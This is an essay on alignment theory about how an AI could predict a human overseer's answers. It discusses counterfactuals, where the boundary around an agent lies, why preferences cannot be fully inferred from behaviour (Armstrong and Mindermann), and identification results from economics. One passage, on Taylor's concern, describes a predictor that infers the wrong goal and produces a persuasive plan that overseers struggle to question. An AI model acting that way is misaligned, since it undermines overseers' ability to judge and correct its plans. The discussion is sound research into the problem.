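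Conditional probability doesn't help. The probability that she approves, given that somebody asks, is the probability of both events divided by the probability that somebody asks. In an exact deterministic model of an evening when nobody asks, both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the same failure in an agent that knows its own behaviour well enough to be certain it won't take some action. If the physics is slightly random, the division works, but the evenings when somebody asks may be unusual, for example because a colleague has just seen a carton split.

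So the reasoner has to alter the scene, which first requires deciding which part of it is the overseer, which changes count as inputs to her, and what stays as it was. The laws of physics don't determine any of these choices. *Agency in Physics* (2020) points out that wind pushing air down a mountainside compresses a gas, just as a person pushing a piston does. When we describe the person as freely choosing to push, we leave out the physical causes of the push, and the paper defines an agent as "the system whose physical links are neglected in a given account". Anyone who says "suppose a colleague asks her" likewise leaves out whatever would have made him ask.

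### The shortest description may be a universe

The 2012 proposal to define a volunteer by the simplest model of their recorded responses relied on a simplicity prior to decide where the person ends and the world begins. Christiano had warned a year earlier that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the simplest model of a person's behaviour may be essentially that description, which does not separate the person from the rest of the universe.

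This could happen because a program could run the universe from its beginning, stop at the right place and time, and read off what the person does. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so specifying one cubic metre during one second takes only about 326 bits. The program would also need instructions for recognising speech, as well as the laws and the starting state, whose length nobody knows. But the overseer's synaptic strengths alone may take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the program could still be much shorter than a description of her brain. If history depends on chance, the program would also have to list enough chance outcomes to arrive at her and not at somebody else, and that list might be as long as a description of her brain.

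Such a program reproduces the record but can't answer a new question. It doesn't need to read the recorded inputs, because the events that produced them are already part of the history it computes. If someone gives it a question about the chute, it still returns what she actually said at that moment, perhaps "sign here, please". The printing law in the toy universe had the same defect.

A programmer could add an instruction that replaces the sounds reaching the person's ears with the supplied question. On the recorded data, the instruction replaces each sound with an identical one, so it makes the program longer without changing its output. The simplicity prior therefore favours the version without the instruction, which can't respond to anything new.

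Christiano's post also considers an agent with far greater resources that simulates the person or controls their surroundings, and so could determine the result of the experiment without the person noticing. He thought a different measure of complexity might solve one or another of these problems, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

### What the box costs

The box in the 2012 proposal sets the boundary between the person and the world. The volunteer receives all new information through one input, such as a screen, and the model only has to predict what leaves through one output, such as a keyboard. The "person" is therefore everything inside the box, including the chair, the air and the food.

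Putting the volunteer in a box doesn't rule out a program that simulates the whole universe, because that program simulates the box too. Random inputs can help. Suppose a radioactive source chooses each of a thousand yes-or-no inputs, and the volunteer's responses depend on all of them. A program that doesn't read the inputs has to store those thousand bits. A program that reads them and inserts them at the box's inlet doesn't, so it is shorter if the inserting instruction takes fewer than a thousand bits. It may still simulate a whole universe, but it responds to new inputs. If the universe is deterministic, however, its starting state also determines what the radioactive source does, and the method fails.

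The box also has to keep out inputs that aren't recorded, such as footsteps in the corridor or a smell of smoke. But sealing it more tightly makes it less like her work, since a warehouse overseer relies on tones of voice and the sound of a forklift.

People may also react to being put in a box, so their answers would depend partly on how they were asked. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader imagined kidnapping someone, putting them in a box and telling them to spend the rest of their life answering some obvious moral question. The captive might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the volunteer in his proposal would have unlimited computing power and could begin by building a very pleasant place to work. But he granted that anyone who had infinitely powerful computers would quickly realise that their situation was hypothetical, and that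 this might change their views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations.

### One resistor, two supplies

Even with the boundary settled, the answer can depend on what lies outside it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses an electrical example, which he credits to another writer, in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* A 1,000-ohm resistor carries a current of 1 milliamp, with 1 volt across it. The circuit may contain a voltage supply, which holds the voltage steady, or a current source, which holds the current steady. The readings are the same in both cases, but they would differ if somebody swapped in a 2,000-ohm resistor.

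| Source | With 1,000 ohms | With 2,000 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage supply | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 0.5 mA |
| Current source | 1 V, 1 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

Nobody could predict the second column by studying the resistor alone, however closely. Wentworth concludes that the model has to include the supply.

The overseer's surroundings can work like either source. Suppose the noise at her desk is moderate all day and so is her temper. In one warehouse, the noise comes straight from the loading bay. In another, a deputy shuts the door whenever the bay gets loud. If the bay had been twice as noisy, she would have lost her temper in the first warehouse and noticed nothing in the second, although her brain is the same in both. We can predict how she would respond to more noise at her ears by modelling her alone, but to predict how she would respond to more noise in the bay, we also need to model the deputy.

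One reader objected that current sources are "a bit fictitious", because engineers usually build them from a voltage supply that adjusts itself to keep the current constant. Wentworth agreed that they are built this way, but replied that such feedback makes a system behave, at the level people deal with, as if its causes ran differently, and that a model at that level can still be right. The deputy is also a feedback controller. The readers noted that such control has limits: a deputy can't shut out an explosion, just as a real source keeps its current steady only within a certain range.

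Another objection was that if nobody swaps the resistor, a claim about what would happen if somebody did is just one more counterfactual. Wentworth accepted that counterfactuals belong to our description of the world, but he thought we have less freedom in choosing them than it might seem, because a description has to match the world to be useful. Some sets of questions also need much less information than others. The resistance and the supply setting are enough to work out any voltage or current in the circuit, but not its mass or the number of protons in a wire. Spoken questions to the overseer may also need little information, since a summary of her opinions, vocabulary and mood would be enough to predict her answers to a great many of them.

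### Three ways to ask about the chute

In the first version, the driver asks from the doorway whether the machine may send the sealed cartons down the chute. She hears the question, but she also notices that he has left his lorry to ask it and that he sounds worried. If he is the man she made the promise to, seeing him reminds her of it. The reasoner also has to invent a reason for him to ask. If the reasoner changes his brain one second before he speaks, his own question will puzzle him, and she may notice. Changing his afternoon instead would probably change hers too, because they were arguing at three o'clock.

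In the second version, the question appears on her console. If she sees plans there all day, she learns little from one more beyond its contents. If the console normally shows only delivery numbers, she will wonder who wrote the message and may think it is a test or a fault. If she has to answer quickly, she can't investigate, but given an hour she might search the log, discover that no program had sent the message, and call an engineer instead of answering.

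In the third version, the reasoner sets her neurons directly. It could give the nerve fibres from her ears the pattern of activity that the spoken question would have caused. She would hear a voice, see nobody and look round for the speaker. Or it could set her brain to a state in which she has just understood the question. She would then be thinking about the chute without having heard anything, and might take the plan for her own idea. To prevent that, the reasoner would have to add a memory of somebody asking, and then she would differ from the real overseer in more than the question. It could also set the nerve cells that move her mouth so that she says yes, but nobody would call that her answer. An intervention has to leave in place the mechanisms that respond to it, and the further inside her brain the reasoner intervenes, the fewer of those mechanisms remain.

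If a machine would actually consult her through the console, it should predict her response to the console. The prediction is then about something the machine could do, and the designer can specify the wording, the time of day and how long she has to reply. There is no natural choice of these details for the general question "what would she say?", and a reasoner that gets the driver's version right can be wrong about the console.

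### Looking for the person in the physics

Ideally, the reasoner would work out from the physics which part of the scene is a person and what counts as her input. *Embedded Agency* explains why this is hard by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same material. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and if the world contains a copy of her, what she controls depends on where one draws the boundary around her. Theories such as AIXI describe agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant survey what a theory of agents like Emmy would need, but they don't define what separates her from her surroundings or how she would respond to other inputs.

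A reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about can be badly wrong about its own options. For example, an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note might look for proofs about what each choice would earn. In logic, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10, because a false condition implies anything. The agent can use Löb's theorem to prove this sentence in advance. It therefore takes the $5, which makes the sentence true. A warehouse machine that reasoned this way might prove that asking the overseer would end in disaster, simply because it was not going to ask.

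Several formal definitions avoid the difficulty of finding the boundary by taking the input and output channels as given. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) places an automaton inside a larger simulated world by marking off three regions, for its input x, its output y and its internal state θ. One rule gives the output, y = π(x; θ), and another updates the state. These rules give a response to every possible input in every state, but only after somebody has chosen the regions.

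In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) also assume a clearly identified system with given inputs and outputs, and ask whether it is an agent. They define a device as a rule that maps the history directly to the next output, and an agent as a system described by the goal it pursues. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability and use Bayes' rule to compare how well each accounts for the behaviour.

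Their test case is a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons. A device there reacts only to its last move and the square ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Suppose the triangle has been moving right across an open floor, goes five more squares to the right, then five up, and reaches the red balloon. Nothing ahead of it changed when it turned, so a device would have had to react in two ways to the same circumstances. Their formulas make the probability that it is an agent at least 96%. Both kinds of description also give counterfactual responses: if somebody moved the balloon, the agent would head for its new position, while the device would react as before. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds that, for a machine with given inputs, internal states and outputs, whether one can consistently interpret it as having beliefs and goals depends only on the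 machine and not on its surroundings. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.)

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adopt a different decision rule if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

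A mouse in the middle of three squares illustrates this. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will switch to choosing left. If the experimenter moves the cheese on a single trial without any sign, the mouse will still choose right. Similarly, the overseer would change her verdict if somebody removed the padding below the chute and told her, but she would approve the plan as before if nobody told her. The answer to "What would she say if the padding were gone?" therefore depends on whether she knows it is gone.

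The definition can also extend an agent's boundary back in time. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. A person counts as an agent without that addition, because people can adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of agency on this definition.

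The method of Kenton and colleagues starts from the results of interventions, which are what we want to predict about the overseer. It uses those results to identify which variables are decisions and what those decisions aim at. Someone who has only watched the mouse on ordinary trials can't use it to find out what the mouse would do if the cheese moved. The method also assumes that somebody has specified how to measure and set each variable.

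Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* comes closer to finding an agent in the physics. Each of its hypotheses covers both the state of the world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation, the bridge transform, then determines roughly which computations the physical universe runs. An agent can locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program. The program also gives a response to any other input, so this definition yields counterfactual responses. But the definition starts from the agent's source code, and nobody has the overseer's. A reasoner that inferred a program from her behaviour would again have to choose between programs like f and g, which differ only when the fire alarm rings.

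Researchers still disagree about whether a correct boundary exists. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as where to draw them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), a speculative paper, proposes choosing the boundary and the description of internal states that together give the highest scores for intelligence and consciousness. That boundary may not be the overseer's skin, since she may well be more capable with her notebook than without it.

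A reasoner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because each boundary gives a definite question and the reasoner only has to keep to the boundary the designer chose. If the notebook is inside the boundary, the person looks up the weight limit and approves the plan, but if it is outside, she guesses and refuses. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) likewise makes the boundary, the scale of observation and the time span of an intervention part of the experimenter's specification.

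*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) assumes that an agent sets the interventions from outside the system, meaning that nothing in the system can change the agent's behaviour. The warehouse machine doesn't meet this condition, because what the overseer said yesterday affects what the machine asks today. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that an agent that weighs hypotheses about whole universes, including itself, can make different predictions from one that weighs only hypotheses about its environment.

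Suppose half of all warehouses have a lenient overseer, whose machine asks about the chute on 90% of evenings, and half have a strict one, whose machine asks on 10%. A machine that leaves itself out of its hypotheses gives its overseer a 50% chance of being lenient, whether or not it asks. A machine that includes itself treats its own asking as evidence and raises that chance to 90%. As with the warning light, 50% is correct if an engineer has just wired the machine to ask. The 90% is correct only if the machine's tendency to ask reflects something about the overseer that the machine hasn't already taken into account.

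## Predicting from a person's goals instead of their physics

Wherever the designer draws the boundary around the overseer, a physical model has to trace what happens inside it. People instead predict one another using a rough model of each other's goals. If a machine could do the same, it would need far less computation, and it might also predict what the overseer would do in situations that the recordings don't cover.

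### The Martian and the Earthling

Dennett compared the two methods in his essay "True Believers" (1981). He imagined Martians so intelligent that they can predict human beings from physics alone, with no notion of belief or desire. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen next. They hear Mrs Gardner ask her husband on the telephone whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, then tell him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating an immense number of physical interactions, and can't understand how the Earthling managed it with so little information.

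Dennett thought the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order the same shares by telephone or by letter, and the market responds in the same way although his body moves quite differently. Anyone who knows that he wants the shares can tell at once that he would have written if the telephone had been dead, or sent a colleague if he had run out of paper. A Martian would have to rerun the physics for each obstacle to reach the same answers. But if Mr Gardner is about to faint at the wheel, only the Martian will foresee it.

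David Lewis worked in the opposite direction in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), supposing that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and want to know what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to explain how the physical facts determine the rest, not to propose a practical method, and he answered with a list of constraints. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly those that a person with his history ought to have. Lewis held that if anyone found two quite different interpretations that perfectly met every constraint on the list, this would only prove that a constraint was missing.

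Lewis's interpreter can predict Karl without knowing his goals, because the physical facts already determine how he would move. The warehouse machine lacks the physical facts, so it tries to make up for them with a guess about the overseer's goals.

### Would a predictor simulate or plan?

Alignment researchers Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor considered which method a real prediction machine would use. In Taylor's paraphrase, Soares argued that an ideal predictor like Solomonoff's could learn a physical model of a person and run it, but a real one would lack the computing power. If a real predictor still predicts people's plans well, perhaps it infers their goal and uses its own planning ability to work out how to achieve it. Its designers would then need to understand how it plans before they could trust its predictions, and the theory of good planning still has gaps.

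Soares's point about computation applies both to simulating the overseer's brain and to finding the right brain to simulate, which is much harder. If each of her 10¹⁴ synapses passes on about one signal a second, simulating those signals takes something like 10¹⁴ operations for each second of her life, and the fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Simulating every molecule would be hopeless. To find the right brain, a reasoner with 5,000 bits still to learn about her could face 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidates if it tried them one at a time. So Soares was probably right that a working predictor would do something else, and faster computers alone won't change that.

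But the predictor wouldn't necessarily plan. One participant in the discussion replied that neural networks can learn approximate models of how a person thinks, and that such a model might predict most behaviour despite being far less complete than a model of the whole brain. An AI wouldn't need a built-in planning faculty to do this, just as it doesn't need a weather faculty to forecast rain. Christiano similarly writes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that ordinary progress in AI will probably produce systems that predict human behaviour fairly well.

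Taylor answered with an example in which shallow patterns wouldn't be enough: someone spends two weeks on a mathematical question that has to be broken into parts. To predict the person's answer correctly, a predictor must also find useful parts to work on, or it will waste its computing time. It has to plan its thinking about as well as the person does, even if it takes different steps. Taylor found this clear for two weeks of thought but less clear for a minute. She also doubted that ordinary neural networks could decide what to think about next. Current language models do this routinely by writing out long chains of reasoning, so the kind of predictor that worried her is no longer hypothetical.

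She worried about fairly accurate predictors, though she thought a very accurate one would be safe. A predictor that plans well but is mediocre at inferring goals could pass its tests and then occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong purpose. Suppose it has inferred that the overseer wants the floor clear by six o'clock, when she really wants the orders shipped by then. On most days both goals lead to the same plan. But when the lorry is late, the predictor may conclude that a week's thought would lead her to an ingenious scheme for stacking everything in the yard. The scheme would look well thought out, so the overseer might have trouble seeing what was wrong with it.

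Another reply was that such errors would correct themselves. For every model with a faulty way of making decisions, there is a closely related model without the fault, and the evidence will favour the better one as soon as their predictions differ. Taylor preferred a system that could repair its faults separately. A system that chooses between complete predictors would need about a million of them to cover every combination of twenty possible faults, while a system that repairs each fault separately would need only twenty repairs. Both methods depend on the fault showing up in the record, so if the lorry has never been late, the record contains no evidence against the goal of a clear floor.

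Soares's argument is therefore strongest for long deliberation, where a predictor can hardly get the right answer without doing comparable work. It is weak when the overseer needs only a few seconds to judge a chute. Taylor said she wasn't fully convinced by the argument and was trying to put it in its best form. Her warning about wrong goals doesn't depend on Soares's argument, because it applies to any machine that predicts by inferring a goal, even if the machine could have predicted some other way.

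### A goal and its opposite

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered how well a reasoner could infer a person's goals from her behaviour even if it already knew her complete policy π. They describe the person as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and represents what she wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π, and contains all her skill, habits and biases.

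For any planner p they define an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R).

Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward gives

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

If p picks the action with the highest score, −p picks the one with the lowest. So we can say that the overseer wants the goods intact and is good at protecting them, or that she wants them smashed but always picks the worst action for that goal, which is to protect them. Both descriptions give the same response to every possible history, so no experiment on her behaviour could tell them apart.

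Many other pairs also fit. She might want nothing and follow π by rote, or she might want, at each moment, the action she is about to take, so that R is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. Any reward function fits any policy if we can choose any planner, since one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs π.

An AI that tries to help her without further assumptions can't guarantee that it will do well. Suppose it can carry a carton or drop it, and she might value either action at 1 and the other at −1. If it always carries the carton, it may do two points worse than the best action each time, which is the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to one point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for every policy the AI might follow, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

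The paper's main claim is that a simplicity prior, the usual remedy, doesn't work here. Any pair that fits has to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Given that program, building the rote planner or the reward for doing whatever the person does takes only a few more symbols, so these strange pairs are among the shortest that fit. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also takes only a few symbols, so the reversed pair is about as short as the original. Both results assume a programming language in which such simple operations have short descriptions.

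Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the strange ones. They argue that the sensible pair has to include the size of each of the person's biases. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such differences for that person. It would also have to specify which of her habits count as mistakes. People disagree about that between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier judgments.

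### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo, who made his comparison with laws and initial conditions in this debate, thought the conjecture was unsupported. The rival view, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the shortest program for her policy π consists of her real planner applied to her real goals. The rote planner would have to contain that program and a little more, so a simplicity prior would favour the intended pair, just as he thought it favoured the true laws of physics over the artificial ones. The pair could be very complicated and still give the shortest program, because the policy is complicated too. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis, but he argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled it out.

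Armstrong replied with an analogy to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and a second unpacks into the same picture plus another complicated one, the second file must be larger unless the extra picture follows easily from the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra one stands for the list of how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. Only the sensible pair yields that list in all its detail. If she is assumed to want whatever she does, the shortfall is always zero.

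Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because under his hypothesis the list does follow easily from the policy. Armstrong granted that it might. But the derivation would have to be short, and nobody has found one. Philosophers and economists have been looking for a long time, though Kokotajlo had pointed out that physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either. The failure is some evidence for Armstrong's side, but far from proof.

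The reversed signs would remain a problem even if the hypothesis were true. Kokotajlo thought the double negation was no worse than the twists that anybody can add to a theory in physics. Armstrong replied that simplicity works in other subjects, which shows that this one is different. The difference seems to be in how people use the result. A physicist uses the whole theory, so the two minus signs cancel. Someone building a helpful AI discards p and gives R to a better planner, so a minus sign on R would no longer cancel.

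This can happen even when the description is sensible. Engineers often say that a system minimises a cost function, and we can just as reasonably say that the overseer minimises breakages. In the notation above, that description is the reversed pair, with breakages in place of the reward. It does harm only if someone then tells a machine to maximise whatever is in the reward's place, which here is breakages.

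Armstrong thought that two bits of information would rule out the strange pairs in the paper, but that others almost as strange would then come first. By the time we had excluded all of those, we would more or less have written the right pair by hand. A reader suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong answered that making such a remark is one more action, and that interpreting it requires an assumption about when people mean what they say.

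People do make these assumptions about one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. Lewis's rule that Karl should want roughly what he ought to want is one such assumption, and it doesn't come from the physical facts about Karl.

### Two goals and a plan nobody has seen

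We can still predict a policy that is already known. The reversed pair has the same entries as the original in every situation, including ordinary deliveries and fires, so a reasoner could always believe that the overseer wants broken goods without ever predicting her actions wrongly.

A problem arises when the reasoner knows only part of the policy and uses a goal to fill in the rest. Suppose she approves a plan if its score is positive. The score is the number of minutes saved, minus 10 for each carton broken under the "goods" goal or for each worker in danger under the "people" goal.

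| Plan | Minutes saved | Cartons broken | Workers in danger | Goods goal | People goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide cartons along a ramp | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, approves | 2, approves |
| Throw cartons from a shelf | 5 | 1 | 1 | −5, vetoes | −5, vetoes |
| Use the padded chute while a driver stands below | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6, approves | −4, vetoes |

The recordings contain hundreds of plans like the ramp and the shelf. In all of them, whatever breaks also lands near somebody, so she would have made the same decisions under either goal. If the reasoner initially assigned the two goals equal probability, it still does, and it gives her a 50% chance of vetoing the chute.

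If we reverse the signs, every score changes sign but she now approves plans with negative scores, so all the verdicts stay the same, including those on the chute. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved is therefore harmless here. The harmful ambiguity is whether she cares about goods or people. Her verdict on one plan to toss empty, unbreakable crates past a colleague's head would settle it.

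This is the same kind of disagreement as the one between f and g over the fire alarm, but a simplicity prior helps less here. The model g had an odd extra clause that added 20 bits to its description, whereas both goals here are short, ordinary and equally easy to write down.

The planner can also vary. She might care about people but overlook the danger when the floor is padded, in which case she would approve the chute, just as she would under the goods goal. A machine that only has to predict her answer can treat the two cases alike, but one meant to help her has to distinguish them, because if she cares about people, she would be horrified to learn about the driver and would want a warning first.

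For the same reason, "what would she say?" is a different question from "what would she say if she made no mistakes?" Her policy contains the answer to the first question, even if we are asking what she would say after an hour's thought. The second question replaces her planner with an ideal one, p\*, and the answer depends on whether p\* is given R or −R. If p\* picks the action with the highest score, p\*(R) protects the goods and p\*(−R) smashes them. We couldn't tell which to expect even if we knew her whole policy.

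### Filling the gaps from other goals

A reasoner rarely has to treat rival goals as equally likely, because it knows something about what people want. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of inferring values that a person has never shown in action. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can tell that he wouldn't want one there. He argues that this is possible because people value most things for the sake of other things. In this case, we know that he values his health and that a scorpion could harm it.

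His example is a woman, Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A good method represents why she does it, whereas a crude one would record only that she likes being vaccinated. The value of an outcome to her is whatever she finds good in the outcome itself, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. If flu is worth −50 to her, she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%, and she sees nothing good in the injection itself, then the injection is worth 0.12 × 50 = 6 to her. If a doctor told her that she was already immune, its value would fall to 0 and she would stay at home, but a behavioural model based on her being vaccinated every autumn would still predict that she would go.

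De Font-Reaulx hopes that this structure extends to catastrophes that have never happened, since they would destroy so much that people are known to care about. That seems right where nearly everyone's basic goals favour the same outcome. The structure helps less with the overseer's chute, because she presumably cares about both goods and people, and the verdict may depend on how she would trade one against the other. Using it also assumes that her values are consistent enough for the calculation. If someone's offer for a box of chocolates depends on her social security number, no chain of reasons explains that offer.

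### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano asked whether perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour would be enough to find their goals. In his "easy goal inference problem", the reasoner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do in every situation. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The problem is easy only compared with the real one, which offers neither the table nor the computing power. Christiano still considered it wide open, even for a simple person in a toy world.

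Christiano wanted machines that do better than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of the overseer reproduces her decisions, mistakes included. To improve on them, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that just by predicting her more accurately. He therefore considers the account of her errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple accounts of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

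Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often assume that people choose rationally apart from some random noise. A common version, the logit rule, gives a better action a higher probability:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀)),

where u₁ is the value to her of approving and u₀ the value of vetoing. If approving is worse by 2 units, she will approve by mistake about 12% of the time.

Real mistakes are seldom so random. Suppose the overseer wants people to be safe but never thinks of the lower floor, and so approves ten plans in a row, each 2 units worse than a veto. The logit rule gives this a probability of 0.12¹⁰, less than one in a billion. A reasoner that uses the rule will conclude that she doesn't care about anyone on the lower floor. It will then predict that she would approve the next such plan even if somebody reminded her of the people below, when in fact a reminder would change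 her mind.

A better noise term would have to describe which considerations occur to her. Christiano suspected that the noise in an accurate model of this kind would be exactly as complex as the brain, because the model has to specify how people think in order to predict what they won't have time to think about. If he is right, separating a goal from noise doesn't make a fully accurate model any simpler. It can still make the model much simpler when a rough answer is enough, as in the example of Mrs Gardner's dinner.

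A more hopeful reader proposed fitting a general model of a learning agent, including a term for the person's goal, to unlimited data about human behaviour. Christiano expected the model to fit the data extremely well but the goal term to be useless. The model might predict the person's action by some other route, and its "goal" could then be set to reward whatever it had predicted. When the reader wrote out the equations, he saw that the goal could indeed be a constant, with everything else contained in the model of the world. He suggested training the model of the world separately first, using data in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to that of the cortex. This approach relies on assumptions about how brains are organised, which may well be correct but don't come from the behavioural data.

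The warehouse machine could avoid all this if it had the whole lookup table and needed only her verdicts, but it has only a small part of the table. If it uses goals to fill in the missing entries, it needs a good account of her mistakes, because any mistake it treats as a preference will carry over into every prediction based on that preference.

### What economists can predict without knowing preferences

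Economists have worked out which predictions can still be made when preferences remain unknown. They use dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person or firm repeatedly picks one of a few actions, knowing that each choice affects later situations. The chooser maximises the expected sum of present and discounted future payoffs. Each choice also depends on random disturbances that the economist can't observe.

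Economists usually assume that they know the discount rate and the distribution of the disturbances. They also assume that people maximise, which excludes the planner who always does the worst thing. Even with these assumptions, the payoffs aren't identifiable. With A actions and X situations, there are A × X payoffs to find. The probabilities of the actions in each situation add up to 1, so the data supply only (A − 1) × X independent numbers, which leaves X payoffs undetermined.

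Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, start from an equation that makes this freedom explicit. Choose any action J as a reference. For every other action a,

u_a = M_a u_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹.

Here u_a lists the payoff of action a in each situation, F_a contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another after that action, β is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. Given the assumptions, the economist can calculate M_a and b_a from the data. Any guess about u_J then produces a complete set of payoffs that fits the observed choices exactly. A counterfactual choice is identifiable if every guess leads to the same prediction.

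A choice with no future consequences shows why some predictions pass this test. Suppose the overseer approves a certain kind of plan 73% of the time. By the logit rule, her payoff from approving is 1 unit higher than her payoff from vetoing. The payoffs might be 1 and 0, or −2 and −3 if she dislikes both options. A bonus of 1 unit for approving raises the difference to 2 in either case, so she would approve 88% of the time. But the effect of doubling the payoff from approving depends on which payoffs are right, and her 73% approval rate fits both. In the first case, the payoff rises to 2, and she again approves 88% of the time. In the second, it falls to −4, below the −3 for vetoing, and she approves only 27% of the time.

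Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove similar results for choices that do affect the future.

| Change | Are the new choices identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to some payoffs | Yes |
| Removing an option | Yes, if the other options still lead to the same situations |
| Changing the payoffs of one action by a percentage | No |
| Giving one group's payoffs to another | Not for a single action; for all actions, only under strict conditions, such as both groups facing the same transitions |
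| Adding an option | Only if its payoffs and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing options |
| Changing what actions lead to | Generally not, without further assumptions about the payoffs |

Future consequences make a person's goals harder to infer, because different combinations of costs and benefits over time can lead to the same choices. Suppose a trader pays an entry cost to join a market for one season, earns 10, and sells her equipment at the end. Ignoring discounting, suppose her choices reveal that joining is worth 4 to her. The entry cost must then exceed the resale value by 6. It could be 6 with worthless equipment, or 10 with equipment worth 4. A fixed subsidy of 2 has the same effect in both cases. But a subsidy that pays half the entry cost is worth 3 to her in the first case and 5 in the second, and we can't tell from her past choices which case she is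 in.

The paper also tests this on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices to estimate those costs and rejected the assumption that they were zero. The two models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict changes in opposite directions when the cost of replanting rises, as it might under a tax on fertiliser. Checking the models only against the planting record, or only on the question about returns, would not have revealed this disagreement.

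When a prediction isn't identifiable, the data may still limit it. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) calculate the full range of answers compatible with the data and mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs. They re-examine a study of exporting firms, which found that subsidies to export revenue give the best return and subsidies to entry costs the worst. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but it still requires assuming that the value a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidies to entry costs could give the best return.

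The economists' results would let us predict how the overseer would respond to a fixed bonus for approving plans or to losing the option to postpone a decision, but not what she would do if she cared twice as much about speed. The results also require her choice probabilities in every situation in the model. If she has only been observed on days when the alarm was silent, then to predict what she would do in a fire, the economist has to assume some form for her payoffs that carries over from those days.

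## Tests on people and on AI models

Researchers have begun to measure how well they can predict a particular person by withholding some of the person's answers or choices and predicting them from the rest. Most use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because it has learned much about people in general from text. These predictors are closest to behavioural models, since none represents the person's brain and few represent what the person wants.

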